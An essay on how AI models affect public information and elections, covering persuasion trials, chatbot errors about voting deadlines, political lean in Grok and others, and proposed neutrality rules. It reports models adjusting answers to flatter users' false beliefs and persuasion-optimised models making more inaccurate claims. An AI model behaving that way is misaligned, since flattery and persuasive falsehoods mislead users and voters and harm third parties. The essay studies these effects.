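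Any useful model would draw questions away from forums, whatever its values. Its values have a smaller effect, for example on whether it sends users to its sources. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, link to sources. Even so, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found that search visits to English Wikipedia articles fell by about 5% relative to the German and French versions after the summaries became standard in the United States in May 2024. That is roughly 100 million visits a month. Evidence that people also write less on Wikipedia is weaker. *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (2025) describes a fall in edits to articles resembling ChatGPT's output as suggestive but inconclusive.

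People who stop posting on public forums withdraw a benefit that they never owed to strangers. Paying for public contributions would address this loss better than limiting AI models.

### What people would otherwise have read

In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Tappin (2026) argues that researchers should judge chatbots against what people would have done without them. In experiments he describes, people who used ChatGPT to learn about crime rates or vaccine safety ended up with more accurate beliefs than people who looked nothing up, and about as accurate as those who searched the web. Chatbots did worse than material by experts in some comparisons but not in others. Most of these experiments used models that are now out of date.

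On this view, El and Zou's tuned Llama should be compared with the copywriter it replaces. If human copywriters misdescribed products in, say, 5% of pitches, a model that does so in 2.6% would improve what shoppers read, even though tuning made it worse. Tappin makes a similar point about politics, where campaign advertising is already full of spin and selective facts.

As Tappin accepts, however, the right comparison depends on the question. Finding out whether AI has improved public discussion requires a comparison with a world without AI, while finding out whether buyers choose the right values requires comparing the model they choose with another they could have had, such as the tuned version with the untuned one. A model can be better than the average political advertisement and still do more damage than a rival that would have cost its user almost nothing extra. The European Union's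 AI Act bans manipulative systems that lead people to harmful decisions they "would not have otherwise taken", but according to Tappin neither the Act nor its guidelines specify which alternative to compare against.

Zhang (2024), in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition*, argues that rival sources can correct most false or biased chatbot answers. Chatbots compete on quality with each other and with search engines, newspapers and television. Not every user has to be careful, because a company that loses its critical users has a reason to improve the product for everyone. Zhang cites evidence that most people relied on established news sources during the Covid-19 pandemic and that readers tend to distrust headlines written by AI.

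The argument that customer choice keeps AI models accurate is more convincing for users than for other people. Customers who leave an inaccurate chatbot put pressure on its maker, but a model that writes persuasive falsehoods for other people to read may be doing what its customer wants. Readers then have to rely on other sources for corrections, which can come quickly. In May 2023, an AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) recounts that officials soon confirmed nothing had happened, but Dow futures, which are bets on American share prices, had already dipped. Anyone who sold during the dip got a lower price because of a picture someone else had made.

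Zhang also concedes that the market fails if chatbots reproduce newspapers' work without paying and deprive them of income, since consumers may not notice the damage until much later. This is a large concession, because competition among sources is supposed to rely on newspapers and reference sites to catch chatbots' mistakes, and AI summaries will weaken both if they take away their readers.

### Persuasion and free judgment

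Suppose a leaflet written by AI persuades a woman to oppose a new bypass, and her town votes against it. On one liberal view, the leaflet has harmed nobody, because she weighed the argument and made up her own mind. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon gave a precise version of this view in *A Theory of Freedom of Expression* (1972). He argued that restrictions on speech cannot be justified by the false beliefs people form because of it, or by the harmful acts they commit merely because it convinced them that those acts were worth doing.

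In *The Market for Goods and the Market for Ideas* (1974), Coase asked why intellectuals want governments to regulate goods but not ideas. Ideas affect third parties at least as much as goods do, and no practical system could charge everyone who spreads an idea for the harm it does or pay them for the good. By the usual economic reasoning, the case for regulation is therefore stronger for ideas than for goods. Coase wanted people to apply the same standard to both markets and did not propose controlling the press. But a critic of buyer choice who counts persuasion as an externality has to explain why a charge on one-sided chatbot answers should not also apply to newspapers, novels and sermons.

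One possible answer is that scale can prevent correction. A leading chatbot reaches more people than any newspaper, though reaching more readers does not by itself make an argument wrongful. The rivals Zhang describes correct each other only if they make different mistakes, and Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies leaned in largely similar directions, possibly because they learned from much of the same internet data. A user who switched between them might never notice the lean.

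This is a reason to keep sources varied, but not to dictate what each one says. From 1949 to 1987, American regulators required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present them fairly because radio frequencies were scarce. Zhang notes that they dropped the rule once listeners had many other sources. Chatbots face no comparable scarcity. Joshi adds that a duty to present diverse views would infringe free speech, and that checking compliance would mean reading people's most private conversations.

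Readers can allow for the bias of a newspaper they know to be conservative, but not for bias they have no reason to suspect. Tsirtsis and colleagues examined a button on X that asks Grok to explain a post. They collected 1,170 claims that Grok made in response to 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. For pro-choice posts, 35% of the claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most of the claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. Much of the difference came from one instruction, which told Grok to offer insights "challenging mainstream narratives". Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant.

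X publishes these instructions, but few people who press the button will have read them, and the people who wrote the posts did not choose them. Disclosure is consistent with Scanlon's principle because it would leave readers free to judge for themselves. The AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated text about matters of public interest, but Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that this requirement covers most platforms. A label that says only "edited by AI" would not show which way the edits lean. Regular published tests like theirs would be more useful, and would not require anyone to decide which opinion is correct.

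Falsehood is the clearest case, because a reader who relies on an invented fact can reason well and still reach a false conclusion. Even so, American law forbids only some falsehoods. It bans deceptive sales practices, so a seller could be liable for the imaginary silicone watch case. But in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military honours, and most false posts about the news are legal. Zhang illustrates the risk of broader bans with China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which prohibit "false or harmful information" in the same article as content that threatens national unity or the socialist system.

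Kazeev and Phan's rule for sales pitches, that a model may persuade but not make things up, could extend to anything written for publication. If developers apply the rule themselves, it avoids much of this danger, because users can still write and publish whatever the law allows and lose only the model's help in making up evidence. The rule would not cover the campaign rhetoric that El and Zou's judge called populist, or a leaflet that selects true facts to favour one side.

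## Influence on elections

A voter who believes a false claim about a candidate may never find out, because she cannot see how the other candidate would have governed, whereas a shopper who believes a false sales pitch usually finds out when the goods arrive. Other people also bear most of the harm from the voter's mistake. Users therefore have little reason to care how accurate an assistant is about politics, an incentive problem that economists described long before chatbots existed.

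### Rational ignorance and rational irrationality

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), Anthony Downs argued that most citizens gain too little from studying politics to justify the effort. Economists call this rational ignorance. Suppose one of two candidates would make each of 100 million citizens 1,000 dollars better off, and one person's vote has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the result. A careful vote for the better candidate is worth

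100,000,000 × 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10,000 dollars

to all citizens together. The voter's own share is 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 dollars, a hundredth of a cent. An hour of research would cost her far more than that.

Suppose a more accurate assistant would lead one user in 20 to vote for the better candidate instead of the worse one. Each user who switches to it would bring the country an average benefit of 500 dollars, of which her own share would be one two-thousandth of a cent. She would not accept slightly slower replies for that. She also chooses one assistant for everything, so she can't choose its political accuracy separately from its skill at emails and spreadsheets.

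Chatbots make political information easier to get. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described how David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, prepared for a school board election. He uploaded an hour-long video of a campaign forum and asked a model which candidate most closely matched his views. Few people would watch the whole forum, so a rationally ignorant voter may learn more with a chatbot than without one. However, she would still have to watch the video to check the answer.

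Bryan Caplan added a second problem, rational irrationality, in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007). People enjoy some beliefs, for instance those that flatter their own group, and keep them when being wrong does them little harm. A man who is sure that imports impoverish his country loses nothing noticeable by voting on that belief, but he would lose a great deal by refusing to buy anything made abroad. Downs's voter doesn't mind whether her assistant is accurate about politics, whereas Caplan's voter prefers an inaccurate one that agrees with him. If that agreement is worth even one cent to him, it is worth 100 times his own share of the benefit from a careful vote.

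Some evidence supports Caplan's version. Free Systems' *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* cites research in which models adjusted their answers to match users' stated beliefs, even false ones. It also cites research suggesting that users prefer chatbots that share their politics, even though these chatbots leave them less informed.

The best reply to Downs is that people do vote, even though he calculated that it isn't worth their trouble. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan explained this in *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007) by assuming that voters care about other people. If a voter gives each fellow citizen's gain a thousandth of the weight she gives her own, a careful vote is worth about 10 dollars to her, and the more accurate assistant about 50 cents. She might accept a little inconvenience to use it. The reply works less well against Caplan, because a public-spirited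 voter who enjoys his beliefs thinks he is already voting for the common good and sees no need for a better assistant.

### Trials with voters

Models can influence voters in two ways. A campaign can set up a model to argue for its candidate, which makes the campaign the buyer and the voter a third party. A voter can also consult an assistant she chose for other reasons, and her vote then affects everyone the winner governs. Nearly all the large trials test the first kind of influence, deliberate persuasion.

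In December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues published a set of trials in *Nature*. According to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), 2,306 Americans said before the 2024 presidential election how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each then talked to a model that argued for one of the candidates. The researchers had told the model to be positive, respectful and factual. It exchanged three rounds of messages with each participant and adapted its arguments to their stated preferences.

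*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that these conversations raised support for the model's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of the effect remained a month later. The effect was larger for people who had opposed the candidate. About six minutes with the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Trials before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland also moved people towards the model's candidate. In Massachusetts, the effect on support for a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs reached double digits, perhaps because voters had thought less about psychedelics than about Trump.

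A shift of a few points on a preference scale is most likely to change the votes of people who were already close to undecided. Someone who moves from 10 to 14 probably still intends to vote against the candidate.

A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* the same month. It included three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would have an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Between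 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. These effects are larger than the American ones, probably because it is easier to change someone's mind about a single policy than about Trump.

The study also tested what makes a model persuasive. Training with ten times more computing power was associated with 1.6 points more persuasion. Telling the model about the participant's views and background added only about 0.4 points. Instructing it to focus on facts and evidence helped most, raising the effect from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

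Training models to persuade also worked. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one model to predict which reply would change a person's mind most. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one that this model scored highest. This method raised the effect of a small open Llama model, which can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. A campaign that dislikes a leading developer's rules could therefore tune its own model.

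*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two American studies in which tailored or interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues agree that tailoring adds little, but in a far larger sample they found conversation 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes a later trial in which 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most economists on some question discussed it with ChatGPT in December 2025 and January 2026. The researchers told some participants beforehand that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the opposing party, which made the model less persuasive. Such warnings could help people resist a slanted model, but the model in this trial had been instructed to remain truthful and argue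 for the economists' consensus. Warnings about bias can therefore also make good arguments against mistaken beliefs less persuasive, and politicians have a motive to issue them.

### Persuasive and less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But most changes that made a model more persuasive also made its claims less accurate.

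| Change | Persuasion, in points | Accurate claims, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| Sending the reply with the highest persuasion score (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling a large Llama model to make things up | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.5 |

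False claims seem to be a side effect of persuasion rather than its cause. Voters respond to the number of claims, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 29.7% of them, or roughly 6 or 7, were inaccurate. The average condition produced fewer than one inaccurate claim per conversation.

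A campaign can buy the more persuasive model without wanting to deceive anyone. It gains votes, while the public is harmed by the model's false claims, as El and Zou's simulated voters were. In Lin and colleagues' trials, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than models arguing for left-leaning ones in all three countries, even though they were instructed to be factual.

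### From paid participants to campaigns

The participants in these trials had reasons to pay attention that most voters lack. Researchers paid them, and Lin's participants knew that the model would try to persuade them. British participants could stop after two turns and keep their fee, but they went on for seven on average. Many evidently found the conversation interesting, though they had already signed up for a study. Participants in the trials also heard only one side at a time, whereas voters hear competing messages during an election.

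Tappin, who co-authored the *Science* paper, thinks the larger obstacle to mass persuasion is attention, since far fewer people may be willing to talk politics with a campaign's chatbot for 5 or 10 minutes than to sit through a 30-second advertisement. Vargiu and Nai put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. If an advertisement reaches 40% of voters and moves 0.5% of the people who see it, it moves 0.2% of all voters. A chatbot that reaches only 2% of voters and moves 3% of the people who talk to it would move 0.06%. If two thirds of that effect fades in a month, a conversation in early October would have even less effect in November. Tappin also says the evidence on whether chatbots persuade better than video advertisements is mixed.

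Getting voters' attention is much less of a problem for an assistant they already use, because they start the conversations themselves. But an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to win them over, so its effect on each person is probably smaller than in the trials. The trials are evidence that conversation can change political opinions, but they don't show how much the everyday leanings of a popular assistant do.

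### When small shifts change a result

If an assistant advises some share of the voters, its effect on the result is that share multiplied by the average shift among them. Let aᵢ be the share of voters who consult assistant i, and sᵢ the number of points by which it moves the lead among them towards candidate A, with a negative number for a move towards candidate B. The lead in the whole election changes by

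a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₖsₖ.

Each person who switches candidates changes the lead by two votes, since one candidate loses a vote and the other gains it. If a net 1% of an assistant's users switch to A, s is 2.

In Georgia in 2020, Joe Biden beat Trump by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million, a lead of 0.24 points. If a tenth of those voters had asked an AI assistant whom to vote for, and a net 1.2% of them had switched from Biden to Trump, those 6,000 people would have moved the margin by 12,000 votes, enough to reverse the result. It is realistic to assume that a tenth of voters might ask in 2026. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 American adults in late September, found that 10% had used AI to decide whom to vote for in the midterms or planned to. It also found that 21% had used AI to learn about a candidate or an issue or planned to, so about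 11% would use it only for that.

Assistants with opposite political leanings partly offset each other's effects on an election. Suppose some assistants advise 8% of voters and shift the margin among those voters 2 points to the left, while another advises 2% and shifts the margin among them 4 points to the right. The overall margin moves 0.08 × 2 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points to the left. If both shifts were to the left, it would move 0.24 points, about the size of Biden's 2020 lead in Georgia.

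Evidence on which case is more realistic is limited. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. When the answers were biased, Grok's mostly tilted right and those of the other three tilted left, according to News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). These slants would partly cancel, by an amount that depends on how many people use each chatbot. But a slanted answer does not necessarily change a vote, and nobody has measured s for any of these products in an actual election.

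A shared lean matters more than a campaign's persuasion of the same size because nobody pays to offset it, whereas parties answer each other's advertisements with their own. An assistant's lean also affects every contest at once. Suppose 63 close races would otherwise end with leads spread evenly between 5 points for one party and 5 for the other. Shifting every lead 0.2 points towards the same party would change the winner in 63 × 0.2 ÷ 10, or about 1.3 races on average, which could decide control of a closely divided chamber.

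Buyer choice could reduce AI models' influence on elections in one way. If users choose assistants that already agree with them, a left-leaning model will be used mostly by left-wing voters, whose support it can increase only a little. Lin and colleagues' models had only a slight effect on people who already supported the candidate the models promoted. Assistants that agree with each user's politics may therefore barely change a candidate's lead, though they leave users' mistakes uncorrected. A single popular assistant with a mild lean that its users mistake for neutrality poses a greater risk to the election result.

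### Answers to voters in 2026

An AI assistant's wrong answers can affect elections without persuading anyone. A voter who gets the wrong deadline may not vote at all. If the assistant's users mostly favour one party, these errors reduce that party's vote.

Innovating for the Public Good's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode in 63 close races for the House, the Senate and governorships. The nonprofit hired a consultancy, which took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to match what people ask. In a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9% of answers could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

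In the test reported in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In Michigan's fourth congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones, which is more harmful than giving earlier ones. Of the questions about voting asked in Spanish, 32% got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

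Some companies disputed parts of this, according to NPR's report on the test, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. OpenAI also objected to some findings. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, and SpaceX, which owns Grok, did not respond to NPR.

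Tests using other methods found similar weaknesses. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write guides for addresses in every American county, more than 3,000 in all. The chatbots failed to name the address's congressional district 48% of the time. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that did not exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. OpenAI and Anthropic had advertised partnerships to supply reliable election information. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

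None of these tests measured whether people voted differently or missed a deadline, so the effect of the models' answers on the midterms is unknown. The difference between one error in three and one in ten is large, but no customer could have seen it without checking answers about 63 races. A person who subscribes to Claude for programming has very little reason to leave because of its answers on Michigan deadlines, even if she reads about them.

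### Rules for political neutrality

The simplest remedy is for models to decline to say whom to vote for. NPR tested whether five chatbots would decline, and four produced lists of candidates when pushed. Refusing would remove the most direct influence, but a model that recommends no one can still favour a candidate through its choice of facts. It would also take away the help that Rand got with his school board election, where few other sources exist. A model could compare the candidates' stated positions with the user's and still decline to say who deserves to win.

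A second approach is to require even-handedness, meaning that a model gives people on both sides the same quality of help. Developers can test for it by sending pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending a tax cut and one for an essay attacking it, and comparing the results. Anthropic published a test of this kind in November 2025. But a model can be equally willing, fluent and polite on both sides and still make more false claims for one of them, as in Lin and colleagues' trials. A developer that corrected those claims would restrict the help that side gets more than the other's, and would look biased to people on that side.

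The US government has used its purchases of AI to promote neutrality. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only truth-seeking, ideologically neutral language models. Guidance issued in December, as quoted by Free Systems, forbids developers to deliberately encode partisan judgments in a model's answers "unless those judgments are prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

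This rule has gaps. It covers only deliberate bias, so it would miss a political lean that a model picked up from its training data. The exception also leaves room for a model that guesses its user's politics from earlier conversations and quietly agrees with them, because a company could claim that the user prompted the answer. And an administration that will contest the next election decides what counts as neutral. The rule is one very large buyer's choice, but a developer that prefers to maintain a single model may apply the government's idea of neutrality to the model everyone else uses.

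U.S. courts would probably strike down a law requiring every chatbot to be politically neutral. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social networks, the Supreme Court said that a state cannot restrict private companies' speech to impose its own idea of ideological balance. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech.

Free Systems favors making bias visible. It presents a prototype that gives a neutral answer first and then offers a menu of answers from named political outlooks. A user who wants a libertarian analysis gets one and knows that it is libertarian, so they are less likely to mistake an answer they agree with for a neutral one. This approach fits the buyer-choice view because it forbids nothing. But the menu adds a step, and Free Systems acknowledges that few people might use it.

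### Whether buyers would choose these rules

Customers might choose politically neutral models even if no rule requires neutrality. Free Systems reports research by its author with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer in which Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both liked neutral answers best. This conflicts with the finding that people prefer to use chatbots that share their views, but Free Systems suggests that both are true because people want neutrality when comparing answers and agreement during a conversation. If so, the market outcome will depend on what companies measure, since surveying customers about fairness would lead a company toward neutrality, while counting return visits would lead it toward agreeing with customers.

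Refusals are the least likely to work, because the user notices at once that she isn't getting what she asked for and can ask a rival model instead. Using a menu of outlooks takes her a few seconds, and that time is worth more than the hundredth of a cent she has at stake in voting carefully. She might still use it out of curiosity or a sense of duty.

Under Sunstein's idea of political sovereignty, citizens could vote for rules that they would not choose as customers. But voters have the same tiny personal stake when they choose legislators, and Caplan argued instead that democracies should leave more decisions to markets, because people indulge their false beliefs most freely when they vote. His argument depends on buyers bearing the consequences of their own mistakes, as the man who shuns imports would. A buyer who chooses an agreeable political adviser does not bear them, so this market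 has the same fault that Caplan found in elections.

A rule on the accuracy of voting information is more promising. Caplan's problem hardly arises, since people do not want to believe the wrong registration deadline. Users cannot tell which assistant gets it right, so few would object to a rule requiring every answer about deadlines or polling places to link to the state's official website. Nobody would have to judge which political views are neutral, and regulators could check compliance by asking the questions voters ask, in both English and Spanish.
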